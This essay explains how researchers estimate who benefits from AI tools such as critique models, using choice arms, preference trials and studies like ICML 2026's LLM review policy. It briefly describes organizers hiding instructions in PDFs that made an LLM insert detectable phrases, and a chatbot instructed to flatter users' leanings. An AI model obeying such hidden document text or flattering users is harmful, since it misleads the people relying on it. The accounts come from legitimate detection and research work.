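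Several levels of one kind of encouragement are easier to interpret than a mixture of kinds. A bonus and a default that both produce 70% take-up should give the same average result. If they don't, at least one has probably affected results other than through take-up, or they have attracted different people. Bonuses appeal to reviewers who want the money, and defaults work on those who don't bother to change settings, so the two may not bring reviewers to the tool in the same order.

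Even a single kind of encouragement can create defiers, for instance if a larger bonus offends some reviewers and they stop using the tool. *Marginal Treatment Effects and Monotonicity* (2024) shows that such reactions affect some averages more than others. An ATT calculated from the curve requires the weakest encouragement to be the weakest for every reviewer, and an ATU requires the strongest to be the strongest for every reviewer. Both conditions are stricter than the one for a LATE. The ATE needs no such condition if researchers can extend the outcome curve correctly to 0% and 100% take-up. Nobody uses the tool at 0% and everybody does at 100%, so the order in which people joined doesn't matter.

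### When take-up varies too little

Extending the curve is often the hard part, because a study can measure effects only over the range of take-up it produces. In Carneiro and colleagues' whole sample, predicted probabilities of attending college ran from 3% to 98%, but the ranges were much narrower among men with similar characteristics. They therefore reported no ATE, ATT or ATU from their flexible model. The model with bell curves gives all three, but only because its formula extends the curve to the ends. It implies infinitely large gains and losses there, so they had to cut off the extremes to get finite numbers.

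A researcher can calculate bounds on the ATE without assuming a formula. In the five-group trial, aided results are missing only for the 10% of reviewers who decline even the strongest encouragement. They catch 80.5% of errors unaided and could catch anywhere from 0 to 100% with the tool, so its average effect on them lies between −80.5 and +19.5 points. Adding a tenth of that to the 5.85-point gain at 90% take-up puts the ATE between −2.2 and 7.8 points. If the trial had made a single offer with 50% take-up, half of the aided results would be missing and the ATE could be anywhere from −31 to 19 points. Heckman and Vytlacil show that the width of such bounds depends on how widely take-up varies.

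Mogstad, Santos and Torgovitsky developed a general way to narrow these bounds with assumptions about the shape of the curve. A computer searches all the curves that fit the data and the assumptions for the lowest and highest values of the average the researcher wants. In the example, assuming that more reluctant reviewers never gain more than eager ones reduces the upper bound from 19 to 12.5 with the single offer, and from 7.8 to 5.45 with graded encouragement.

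If researchers using the single offer wrongly assume that the tool never harms anyone, their bounds become 6.25 to 19, which exclude the true ATE of 5. With graded encouragement, they could detect the mistake, because average results fall as take-up rises from 70% to 90%.

A more ambitious approach is to fit a straight line to the MTE. In *Beyond LATE with a discrete instrument*, Brinch, Mogstad and Wiswall (2012) showed that even two values of encouragement are enough to estimate the MTE if it is a straight line. Their method uses the average outcomes of users and non-users separately, whereas the LATE formula combines them.

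Suppose two groups both have access to the tool, and encouragement raises take-up from 30% in the first to 50% in the second. Users average 72 in both groups. Non-users average 71.5 in the first group, where their resistance runs from 0.3 to 1 and averages 0.65, and 74.5 in the second, where it runs from 0.5 to 1 and averages 0.75. If aided and unaided results both change linearly with resistance, u, the aided line is flat at 72. The unaided line rises 3 points for each 0.1 increase in resistance, so it is 52 + 30u. Subtracting the unaided line from the aided line gives the correct curve, 20 − 30u, and an ATE of 5. The same data give a LATE of 8, so applying the LATE to everyone would overstate the tool's average benefit by 3 points.

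This also gives a simple test of whether the LATE applies to other reviewers. If the MTE is flat, the users' average and the non-users' average must change by the same amount between the two groups. Here the users' average doesn't change, while the non-users' average rises by 3.

The method doesn't work for the most common kind of trial, in which the control group can't get the tool. All the aided results then come from the offered group, and their single average isn't enough to determine a line. Researchers who want to use this method should give both groups access and encourage one more strongly.

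The researchers also shouldn't take a good fit as evidence that the lines are right. Two groups produce four averages, and two lines have four unknowns, so the lines fit perfectly even if the true relationship is curved. A third level of encouragement would test the lines. In the example, they predict that at 70% take-up, users will average 72 and non-users 77.5. If the researchers find different averages, they shouldn't use the lines to predict how the most reluctant reviewers would do with the tool.

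## How can one experiment combine free choice with random assignment?

Researchers can find out what a tool does for reviewers who would decline it by randomly assigning reviewers to use it, work without it or choose for themselves. Comparing the three arms gives the average effect for all reviewers (the ATE), for those who would choose the tool (the ATT) and for those who would decline it (the ATU), without assuming anything about the shape of the MTE curve.

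### Working out the two missing averages

In the running example, where reviewers choose the tool only if it helps them, the researchers would observe these results:

| Arm | Average catch rate |
|---|---|
| Must work without the tool | 67 |
| Must use the tool | 75.5 |
| Choice arm: the 70% who take the tool | 77.9 |
| Choice arm: the 30% who decline it | 80 |

The two forced arms differ by 8.5 points, which is the ATE. To split it between choosers and decliners, the researchers use the fact that every arm contains the same mix of people, apart from chance. About 70% of the reviewers in each forced arm would have chosen the tool, although nobody can tell which ones. If these reviewers do as well when they have to use the tool as when they choose it, they average 77.9 in the arm that must use it, and

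75.5 = 0.7 × 77.9 + 0.3 × (decliners' average with the tool)

The decliners average 70 with the tool (calculated from unrounded figures) and 80 without it, so the ATU is −10 points. The arm without the tool provides the choosers' unaided average of 61.4, as the control group does in a trial with a randomized offer, and the ATT is again 16.4 points.

There is a shorter route to the same answers. Let M0 and M1 be the averages of the arms without and with the tool, MC the average of the whole choice arm (78.5 here) and p the share who choose the tool. Then

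ATT = (MC − M0) / p

ATU = (M1 − MC) / (1 − p)

The ATT formula is the same as for a randomized offer, because a choice arm is a group that receives an offer. The ATU formula applies the same reasoning to compulsory treatment, which adds the people who declined the offer.

If overseers instead chose based on confidence, the choice arm would average 68, and the formulas would give an ATT of 1.4 and an ATU of 25. Researchers can therefore use the three arms to distinguish between the two ways of choosing.

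In 1989, Rücker proposed a design for medical trials that combines free choice with random assignment. As *Likelihood based inferences for trials incorporating participant’s treatment choice* describes it, researchers first randomly divide participants into a random group and a choice group, then randomize members of the random group between two treatments. Wennberg and colleagues discussed such trials in 1993, and Long, Little and Lin developed a way to analyse them in 2008. In *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) recommended the design to political scientists as an improvement on experiments that only assign treatments.

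The value of letting people choose can differ between groups. *Paternalism, Autonomy, or Both?* (2021) used forced and choice arms in a field experiment on saving energy. Some households' choices were very informative about whether the treatment was worthwhile. For others, the treatment either raised welfare for both takers and non-takers or lowered it for both, so letting them choose achieved nothing.

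### When few people choose the tool

Dividing by a small share makes an estimate imprecise, as an experiment in Mexico City shows. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 4,500 customers of a pawn lender. Each day a computer assigned each branch to offer the usual contract with no payment schedule, a contract with three monthly instalments and a small late fee, or a choice between the two. Compulsory instalments reduced borrowers' costs by 183 pesos on average, or 19%. Only 11% of borrowers who were offered the choice picked instalments.

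| | Estimated saving (pesos) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (ATE) | 183 | 51 |
| Decliners (ATU) | 192 | 51 |
| Choosers (ATT) | 112 | 528 |

Offering the choice reduced average costs by 12 pesos, with a standard error of 57. Dividing by 0.11 multiplies both numbers by about nine. For decliners, the researchers divide by 0.89, which has little effect.

The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that compulsory instalments save money for people who would decline them, but very little evidence about whether the right people chose them. DiTraglia and colleagues report no evidence that choosers save more than decliners, but the estimated difference has a standard error of 556 pesos. Choosers might save 1,000 pesos more than decliners or 1,000 less, and either difference would exceed the average cost of a loan, which was 942 pesos.

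The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. With 400 reviewers in each arm and a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two arms has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. If 70% choose the tool, the margin is about 2 points for the ATT and 4.6 for the ATU. If 10% choose it, the margin for the ATT is about 14 points, and reducing it to 2 would take about 19,000 reviewers per arm. *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* also warns that particularly small studies can't estimate these quantities reliably.

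### Does being allowed to choose have an effect of its own?

The derivation assumes that a reviewer who would choose the tool gets the same result whether they choose it or someone else imposes it. This might be wrong, because a reviewer who has picked a critique model may feel committed to making it work and read its comments more carefully. DiTraglia and colleagues give the example of a person who would enter drug rehabilitation voluntarily but might respond differently to it if a court ordered it.

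They also point out that the assumption is needed only for people who receive what they would have chosen anyway, not for decliners who have to use the tool. If these decliners resent the tool and work carelessly, their poor results become part of the ATU. That is appropriate for a manager considering making the tool compulsory, since a real mandate would cause the same resentment.

An effect of choosing inflates the estimated ATT, as a reminder that comes with an offer does, and here it distorts the ATU even more. If reviewers in the choice arm catch 2 points more because they feel trusted, the estimated ATT is 19.3, and the estimated ATU is −16.7 instead of −10. The ATE stays at 8.5 because it comes from the forced arms alone. The two wrong estimates still average to 8.5 when weighted by the shares of choosers and decliners, so comparing that average with the ATE won't reveal the problem.

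An evaluator can turn this into bounds. Let e be the average effect of being in the choice arm as such. The corrected estimates are

ATT = (MC − e − M0) / p

ATU = (M1 − MC + e) / (1 − p)

If e is between −2 and 2 points, the original averages put the ATT between 13.6 and 19.3 points and the ATU between −16.7 and −3.3. The tool could be helping decliners on average only if choosing improved results by more than 3 points.

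Medical trials offer a rough idea of how large e might be. *Patients’ preferences within randomised trials* pools data on individual patients, about 57% of whom had a preferred treatment. Those randomly assigned to the treatment they preferred did about 0.162 standard deviations better than indifferent patients. If reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 10, an effect that size would add 2.3 points to the ATT and subtract 5.4 from the ATU. But some patients may prefer a treatment because it has worked for them before. Their better results would then reflect selection on gains, and getting their wish might have had no effect of its own.

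Comparing the tool's apparent effect in the choice arm with its effect in the forced arms can't establish whether choosing itself has an effect. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* suggests this comparison and notes that finding no difference would not prove that choosing doesn't matter. A difference can also arise when choosing has no effect, because people who choose the tool may differ from those who don't. In the running example, choosing has no effect, yet the tool appears to have an effect of −2.1 points in the choice arm and 8.5 in the forced arms.

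A better test uses the whole distribution of results. If 40% of the reviewers in the choice arm use the tool and catch more than 90% of the errors, then at least 40% of those who must use the tool should also catch more than 90%, because that group includes the same sort of people. A clearly smaller share would show that some reviewers do better with a tool they have chosen. The test can miss modest effects, because the share may still reach 40% even if having a choice changed how some reviewers performed.

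### Checking statistical adjustment against a choice arm

Researchers can also use a choice arm to test whether adjustment would have given the right answer without random assignment. They adjust the results of the people who chose, as they would adjust ordinary records, and compare the resulting estimate with the difference between the forced arms. The German mammography study had no such check.

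Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, carried out this comparison with 445 psychology students. They used month of birth instead of a lottery to place 235 students in a randomized experiment and 210 in a self-selected one. Students in the randomized experiment were randomly assigned to a short training in mathematics or vocabulary, while those in the self-selected experiment chose between the two. Both groups attended the same sessions, with the same scripts, and everyone then took a test on both subjects.

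Before assigning anyone, the researchers measured things that might influence the choice, including ability in both subjects, school experience, personality and anxiety about mathematics. Ordinary linear regression with these measures removed 84% to 94% of the bias in the self-selected experiment. Methods based on propensity scores removed about 58% to 96%, depending on the outcome and the method. Propensity scores built only from sex, age, marital status and ethnicity performed poorly.

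This is encouraging for adjustment, but the conditions were unusually good. Shadish and colleagues expected students who feared mathematics to avoid it, so they gave everyone a questionnaire about that fear. An organization's records of its reviewers are more likely to contain job titles and years of service than such attitudes. The students also chose once, before seeing any of the material. A reviewer may open a critique model because something in the code looks odd, and no questionnaire could have collected that information in advance.

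Shadish and colleagues used a brief laboratory task because earlier trials with choice arms had lost so many people. In a health trial by Janevic and colleagues, 62% of those assigned to the choice arm and 65% of those assigned to the random arm refused to take part on those terms. Although these rates are similar, the two arms may have lost different kinds of people, because someone who insists on choosing will tend to leave the random arm and someone who dislikes having to choose may leave the choice arm. Only five students dropped out of Shadish and colleagues' mathematics and vocabulary experiment.

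### Asking people before assigning them

Researchers don't need a choice arm if they know beforehand who would choose the tool. *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) describes a fully randomized preference design, in which participants state their preference and researchers then randomize everyone regardless of it. The difference between the forced arms is the ATT among participants who asked for the tool and the ATU among those who didn't.

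This also improves precision. If 10% of reviewers would choose the tool, each forced arm of 400 contains 40 of them, and comparing these two groups of 40 directly gives a margin of error of about 4.4 points. The three-arm design has a margin of about 14 points because the 360 reviewers in each arm who would decline the tool add noise.

People may not do what they say, which can bias the estimate of the ATT. Suppose a third of type C reviewers, who would actually decline the tool, say they want it to please their employer. The group asking for the tool then makes up 80% of reviewers, and the tool's average effect in that group is 13.1 points, which understates the ATT by 3.3 points.

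Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, therefore recommend both asking about preferences and keeping a choice arm. They tried this with 3,023 American adults, using television clips of political news and entertainment. Participants said which programme they would watch, then answered unrelated questions so that their first answer would have less influence on what they did later. The researchers then randomly gave each participant either an assigned clip or a free choice.

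Researchers can use the choice arm to check stated preferences against actual choices. In the example, 80% of reviewers say they want the tool, but only 70% of those in the choice arm take it. Those who take it average 77.9, while those who said they wanted it and were assigned it average 76.9. A difference like this could mean that stated preferences are unreliable or that choosing has its own effect, and researchers can't tell which from this comparison.

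Knox and colleagues also show how to allow for some unreliability in people's stated choices. The evaluator sets a limit on how far the average results of people who say they want the tool may differ from those of people who would actually choose it. With only the forced arms and a limit of 2.5 points, the example's estimate of 13.1 becomes a range from 8.1 to 18.1, which includes the true value of 16.4. The range extends 5 points in each direction because the aided and unaided averages could each be off by 2.5.

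Another remedy is to give the answers consequences by promising each reviewer a 75% chance of getting what they ask for and a 25% chance of getting the alternative. A reviewer who wants the tool is then three times as likely to get it by asking for it than by declining it, and so has a reason to answer honestly. In *Choosing Challenge*, Kuruvila, Serra-Garcia and Song (2025) registered an experiment with these odds, in which participants choose between tasks of different length and difficulty, with and without an AI chatbot.

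Researchers randomly decide which reviewers get their choice, so they can compare reviewers who made the same choice. In the running example, reviewers who ask for the tool average 77.9 with it and 61.4 without it. Those who ask to work without the tool average 80 without it and 70 with it. Comparing everyone who used the tool with everyone who didn't would give a difference of 5 points, well below the ATE of 8.5, because reviewers who asked for the tool are overrepresented among those who used it.

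The probability of giving reviewers the option they ask for has to balance their incentive to choose carefully against the precision of the results. At 55%, asking for the tool barely improves the chance of getting it, so a reviewer has little reason to think carefully. At 95%, the incentive is strong, but few people receive the option they rejected, and the margin of error is about 2.3 times as large as with an even split. At 75%, it is only 15% larger. At any of these probabilities, the comparisons are valid within each group of reviewers who gave the same answer. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) notes, for a related design, that truthfulness matters only for interpreting those answers as preferences. Reviewers who don't get what they asked for may also be disappointed and work less carefully, which would make the option they wanted look better than it is.

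Researchers can learn more by asking how *much* people want the tool. Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg set out a general theory of such "selective trials" in 2012. In a simple version, each reviewer bids the most they would give up for the tool, in money or in extra minutes of work. A random draw then sets the amount required, and everyone who bid at least that much gets the tool for that amount. Reviewers have reason to bid what the tool is worth to them, because a higher bid could make them give up more than that, and a lower bid could lose them the tool at an amount they would have accepted.

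Among reviewers with the same bid, only the draw determines who gets the tool. Researchers can therefore estimate the tool's effect at each level of willingness to pay, and so measure the resistance that the MTE treats as unobserved. Some reviewers would pay to avoid the tool, so the range of prices must include payments *to* the user. DiTraglia and colleagues preferred an ordinary choice at no charge, which is easier to run in a busy shop and doesn't depend on bids predicting behaviour. However, they learned about choosers and decliners at only one price.

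### Randomizing only people who don't mind

Many organizations are unwilling to override a strong preference. In 1989, Brewin and Bradley described a design that avoids doing so by asking people whether they have a preference and randomizing only those who don't. Knox and colleagues criticize this design because it measures the effect only for people with weak preferences or none. Such people may also be scarce. *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial* mentions a depression trial with 145 patients, of whom 32 preferred medication and 85 preferred psychotherapy, leaving at most 28 to randomize.

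ICML's 2026 experiment was similar but had a far larger pool of potential participants. The conservative policy barred reviewers from using an LLM at all. The permissive policy let them use one to understand the paper and related work and to polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. ICML asked reviewers which policy they preferred, and asked authors whether they required the conservative one.

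| Stated preference | Reviewers | Included in the reviewer experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2,726 (16.2%) | None |
| Permissive | 5,711 (33.9%) | None |
| Either | 8,387 (49.9%) | 1,920 |

The 1,920 reviewers were willing to work under either policy, and all of their assigned papers allowed the permissive one. Random assignment put 1,008 of them under the conservative policy and 912 under the permissive one. Comparing the two groups therefore identifies the policy's effect on flexible reviewers with that kind of workload. It doesn't show how a ban would affect LLM enthusiasts, who might lose the most from it, or how permission would affect reviewers who prefer to work without an LLM.

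Even a reviewer who chose "either" may still have had a preference, because anyone whose own paper required conservative reviewing had to be willing to review under that policy too. A reviewer who liked using an LLM but didn't want one used to review their own submission would have had to accept the ban on LLMs in their own reviewing.

ICML's rules originally allowed the organizers to put some reviewers who preferred the permissive policy under the conservative one. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened to nobody who strongly preferred LLM use. Randomly overriding a few hundred preferences would have shown how a ban affects enthusiasts, but it might have driven some away. In the surveys behind *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025), about 40% of respondents said they would be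 hampered and might stop reviewing if they couldn't use an LLM for writing.

The policy made little difference in the published results. Dudík and colleagues compared the two randomized groups on 940 papers that had at least one review from each. Reviews under the permissive policy were 199 characters longer (95% confidence interval 44 to 354). Scores on a scale from 1 to 6 differed by 0.002 points (−0.067 to 0.071). Area chairs' ratings of review quality did not differ significantly.

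In a second experiment, the organizers randomly switched 10% of the papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy to the conservative one. Papers that stayed under the permissive policy received reviews about 7% longer, and area chairs rated those reviews slightly higher, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Acceptance rates were 26.5% for these papers and 27.0% for the switched ones. Switching a paper also changed who reviewed it, because only papers under the permissive policy could go to reviewers who had asked for that policy. The difference in quality may therefore come partly from the reviewers and not from their use of an LLM. This makes the result more useful to an author choosing a policy than to a conference that wants to know how LLMs affect a reviewer's work.

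Neither experiment had an arm that required LLM use. For the flexible reviewers, the permissive policy was a choice arm, where they could decide whether to use an LLM within certain limits. The conservative policy was a forced arm without an LLM, provided that reviewers obeyed it.

Some reviewers used an LLM despite being under the conservative policy. The organizers had hidden instructions in the PDFs that told an LLM to include two particular phrases in its output, and they detected 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers. All 506 had asked for the conservative policy or said they would accept it, so their answers were a poor guide to what they would do. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the method may catch only the most careless cases, in which a reviewer gives the paper to an LLM and copies out the result.

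The organizers deleted these reviews but took no action against reviews that the same test flagged under the permissive policy. Deleting careless reviews from only one group can make that group look better. Here the effect is probably small, because the test flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the conservative policy. To explain the whole 199-character difference, the deleted reviews would have to average about 13,000 characters more than the rest, and the average review was only about 3,500 characters long.

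Undetected use is a bigger problem because it makes the effect of using an LLM hard to calculate. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified 48.2% of sampled reviews from the randomized conservative group as human-written, compared with 35.4% from the permissive group, a gap of about 13 percentage points. The gap in reported use in the anonymous survey was 69 points, but that figure includes all reviewers, even the enthusiasts, and depends on honest answers. The detector analyzes only the text of a review, so it would miss a reviewer who used an LLM to understand a proof.

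Dudík and colleagues argue that reviewers' disregard for the rules can't alone explain the near-zero results, because the policy did change how much they used LLMs. The results rule out more if that change was large. If the policy changed use by 69 points, the confidence interval for scores excludes an average effect of more than about 0.1 points among the reviewers whose use the policy changed. If it changed use by 13 points, an effect of half a point in either direction remains possible.

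## Do people choose AI help where it helps them?

If people choose a tool where it helps them most, those who want it should gain more from it than those who don't. Researchers can test this by asking people whether they want the tool, assigning it by lottery, and comparing its effect on choosers (the ATT) with its effect on decliners (the ATU).

In the running example, the ATT minus the ATU is +26.4 points if reviewers choose by gains and −23.6 points if they choose by confidence. It would be zero if their choices were unrelated to how much the tool helps.

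The same test works across tasks, by comparing the tool's effect on tasks where a person wants help with its effect on tasks where they don't. The answers can differ, because a programmer who gains little from a critique model overall may still know which files to use it on.

### Asking for a chatbot before a lottery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran this test across tasks with 1,510 American adults. Each participant worked on ten of 30 decision problems, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing savings between a bank account and shares, or deciding how much money to give a stranger. After reading a problem, participants said which way they were leaning and whether they would rather discuss this problem or a later one with an AI chatbot. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone a small reason to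 answer honestly. Otherwise, they randomly assigned each participant no chatbot for some problems, an ordinary chatbot for others, and a chatbot instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning for the rest.

Participants could expect the same number of conversations whichever answer they gave, so their answers show which problems they wanted help with but give little evidence of who likes AI in general.

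The main outcome was polarization, the gap in final choices between people who had first leaned in opposite directions. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it mostly offered arguments for what the participant was already inclined to do. It narrowed the gap by 0.201 where participants had asked for AI and by 0.198 where they hadn't. If these estimates are independent, the margin of error for their difference is about 0.16, so the effect could still be moderately larger or smaller where participants had asked for AI.

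Participants did ask for AI more often on problems where they later found the conversations more useful and enjoyable. They also asked for it more often on problems that had a correct answer or took longer to solve, and less often on moral problems.

Participants' ratings of the chatbot don't establish that it improved their decisions, because they didn't know what they would have decided alone, and someone who has just asked for a conversation may put more into it. Reduced polarization isn't a measure of quality either, because a person who was leaning toward the right answer does worse by moving away from it. Accuracy is a clearer test. On the seven problems with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on average. Conlon and Schwardmann report this figure for all participants together, without separating those who asked for AI from those who didn't.

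Comparing the effect of AI in cases where people requested it with its effect in cases where they didn't would probably have been inconclusive. When people request AI in half the cases, the difference in effect between the two halves has about twice the standard error of the overall effect. Here, the margin of error for that difference would be at least 0.16 standard deviations, which is larger than the overall effect on accuracy.

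The results for the more agreeable chatbot are another reason to distinguish how people feel about their answers from how accurate they are. On problems without a correct answer, it raised people's certainty in their choice more than the ordinary chatbot did (0.19 against 0.12 standard deviations). On problems with a correct answer, it seemed to reduce errors less, although that difference could be due to chance. People weren't entirely misled, since they rated the agreeable chatbot slightly less useful.

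Conlon and Schwardmann also compared people by how often they used AI outside the experiment. The ordinary chatbot reduced polarization by 0.26 standard deviations among those who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the others. Perhaps people use AI more when it influences or helps them more. But frequent users may also have learned through practice to get more out of a conversation, in which case the larger effect is a result of their choice to use AI rather than a reason for it.

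### Wrong beliefs about time

People may also choose a tool for a gain that doesn't exist. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied small jobs such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. Each job had an easy and a harder version. One group of 600 people predicted how much time and effort the jobs would take with and without AI. The study randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the jobs either alone or with a chatbot, which they had to prompt at least once.

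| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time, in seconds | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Actual time | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |
| Actual time, easy versions only | 60.2 | 70.2 | −10.0 |
| Predicted effort, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People estimated their own speed well but expected the AI to be twice as fast as it was. People using AI spent more than half their time writing the prompt. The overall saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant, and AI made people slower on the easy versions of the jobs. Yet when Yu and colleagues let another 498 people choose whether to use AI, they used it for 38% of the easy jobs.

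This doesn't prove they chose badly. The 10-second loss is an average over everyone, including people who would never have used AI for such a job, and a person who is stuck on a spelling mistake may well save time. AI also reduced effort, though by less than people expected, and some may have been willing to lose a few seconds for that. People used AI more for the harder versions (57%), where it must have saved time (about 25 seconds, if the two versions were equally common), so their choices went in the right direction, even if they used AI more often than speed alone would justify.

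Yu and colleagues' results also illustrate selection bias. Among people who were free to choose, those who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99). Yu and colleagues treat this as evidence that AI saved no effort, but AI clearly reduced effort in their own randomized comparison. The most likely explanation is that people chose AI for the tasks they found hard.

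A third experiment, with 592 people, provides evidence that using AI becomes a habit. Participants were randomly assigned to do two jobs with AI, do two jobs alone or fill in a personality questionnaire. They then did two easy jobs with AI available. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these jobs, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Working alone first made no significant difference compared with the questionnaire, so the earlier use of AI explains the gap.

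The groups were assigned at random, so they should have had about the same amount to gain from AI at the start. The 17-point difference in take-up must therefore come from something the first two jobs changed. That could be habit from repetition, familiarity with the chat window, or a change of belief, since people who had used AI were less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues measured later use within the same session, so the effect may fade quickly. But researchers who make reviewers use a tool and then put the same reviewers in a choice arm should expect inflated take-up.

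People were also poor at predicting their own use. A separate sample said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of the jobs, while people who did the jobs used it for 47%. This is a problem for experiments that ask people in advance whether they would choose AI. However, the measure of use is crude because it counts anyone who entered even one prompt, including people who were only curious or wanted to check an answer.

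### Negotiators who declined a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the chips differently, knew only their own values, and tried to finish with a more valuable set. They played three games, each with a different form of help from the same language model. An adviser proposed a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made a move that the player could not veto. On every turn, players decided privately whether to use the help.

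After playing, 44% of players said they would choose the adviser in future, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. But the delegate produced the best results. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible gain from trade, groups without AI scored 0.537. Access to the delegate raised the score by 0.084, and access to the adviser raised it by only 0.006. The evidence for the delegate is weak, because its effect is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so groups were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI.

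The most popular form of help therefore had the smallest estimated effect. Individuals may still have chosen in their own interests. The figures are averages, and players who liked the adviser may have done better with it than they would have with the delegate. Many also said they valued control, which the score doesn't measure.

Players who never let the delegate make an offer scored slightly higher individually (0.218) than those who did (0.201). Players in the earlier groups without AI scored 0.179. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some of the better bargainers preferred to play for themselves. If so, the delegate could have helped its users even though they scored lower than those who declined it, as in the running example when the strongest reviewers decline the tool.

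Another possible explanation is that delegates made better offers, which benefited everyone at the table, including players who declined to use one. If so, a decliner's result depends on how many *other* players delegate, and comparing users with non-users doesn't isolate the effect of delegating. Zhu and colleagues doubt that this explains everything. Players in the adviser games completed about as many AI-assisted trades as those in the delegate games, and the trades were of similar value, but players who declined the adviser did no better than players in groups without AI.

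The survey answers are inconclusive. Players who wanted no AI in future had been the least confident before the games, so they probably weren't declining help because they considered themselves experts. But they also found the games the least demanding, and players who found them less demanding tended to score higher. The players who wanted no AI also aren't necessarily the same people who declined the delegate.

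### When someone is watching

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) reports a field experiment that varied the drawbacks of using AI but not its benefits. Almog used the job platform Upwork to hire 450 freelancers with experience in data annotation or similar work, and asked them to identify the objects in 50 blurred images. For each image, workers gave an answer, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to the AI's answer. They knew that a personnel specialist would evaluate them and that a good evaluation could lead to another job at double the pay.

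The specialist would see only the final accuracy of a random third of the workers. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist would judge how accurate they were likely to be at the same task, again with AI, so the stated criterion gave them no reason to avoid the AI's help.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
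|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Correct answers gained per switch | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Workers used the AI less when the specialist could see it, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. The last row divides the rise in accuracy by the share of switches, and this value stayed almost the same. It would have risen if workers had dropped the least helpful switches first. Almog reached a similar conclusion with a simulation in which cancelling a random 14% of the hidden group's switches reduced its improvement to 20.4 points, compared with 20.3 for the visible group.

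The workers' fear had some basis. Almog later rehired some of them to evaluate one another, and their pay depended partly on how accurate a highly rated colleague turned out to be. These evaluators penalized three additional switches slightly more than one wrong answer. In the original job, telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong record did not change how much they used the AI.

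Such concerns can affect people even when no job is at stake. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports a companion experiment in which 220 online participants were paid a bonus that depended only on answering correctly. Half of them expected a researcher to review their AI use in a one- to two-minute video call. That half switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower.

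Reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment may use the language model less if they think an area chair might read their chat logs, which would make take-up harder to measure. Organizers can reduce this problem by telling reviewers who will see the logs and keeping the logs from anyone who evaluates the reviewers.

### Effort, trust and missed errors

Interviews with everyday users suggest that effort and trust matter too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 12 regular users of generative AI when they accept its output without checking carefully. They said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake and when the AI had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Twelve interviews can't show how common each reason is, and they concern checking AI output, not choosing a tool to check it with.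 But a reviewer deciding whether to open a critique model faces a similar choice, because using one means spending more effort on work that already looks finished.

Some of these reasons are related to the likely gain. People can sensibly check less when a mistake would do little harm, and trust a system with a good record if its next task resembles the earlier ones. Being in a hurry is different, because it makes time for checking harder to spare but doesn't make errors any less likely. In the negotiation experiment, players who trusted AI more beforehand also used it more, although the correlation was modest (about 0.25).

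Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects when a check visibly failed, but when nothing failed, they often missed the defect and remained confident in their work.

Overseers find it hard to use a tool only where it would help, because they don't know which defects they have missed. A critique model is most valuable when a reviewer has overlooked an error, but that reviewer has no particular reason to use the model. By contrast, someone looking at a blurred image or a tax problem can at least tell that it is difficult.

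### How much this says about professional overseers

The best evidence that people choose AI where it helps them more comes from comparing tasks. People ask for AI more on problems that have a correct answer, and use it more for jobs where it saves time. There is much less evidence that the people who choose AI are the ones it helps more, and none of these experiments compares the tool's effect on accuracy, as measured by random assignment, between people who wanted it and people who didn't.

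There is stronger experimental evidence that habit and concern about how one looks to others influence choice than that false beliefs do, because researchers varied the first two at random and take-up changed. False beliefs are well documented, but Yu and colleagues didn't correct anyone's beliefs to see whether use would fall. These experiments also don't show what share of ordinary choices each motive explains. Several motives can operate at once. For example, a worker may know which images are hard and still reject good advice because a manager is watching.

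These other motives affect what researchers can infer from a trial about people who didn't use the tool. If eager and reluctant reviewers differed only in habit and concern for their image, and neither was related to how much they gain from the tool, the effect on compliers would apply to everyone. But it might not apply to everyone if habit or concern for image is related to skill, so researchers need evidence from their own setting before assuming that reluctant reviewers never gain more than eager ones.

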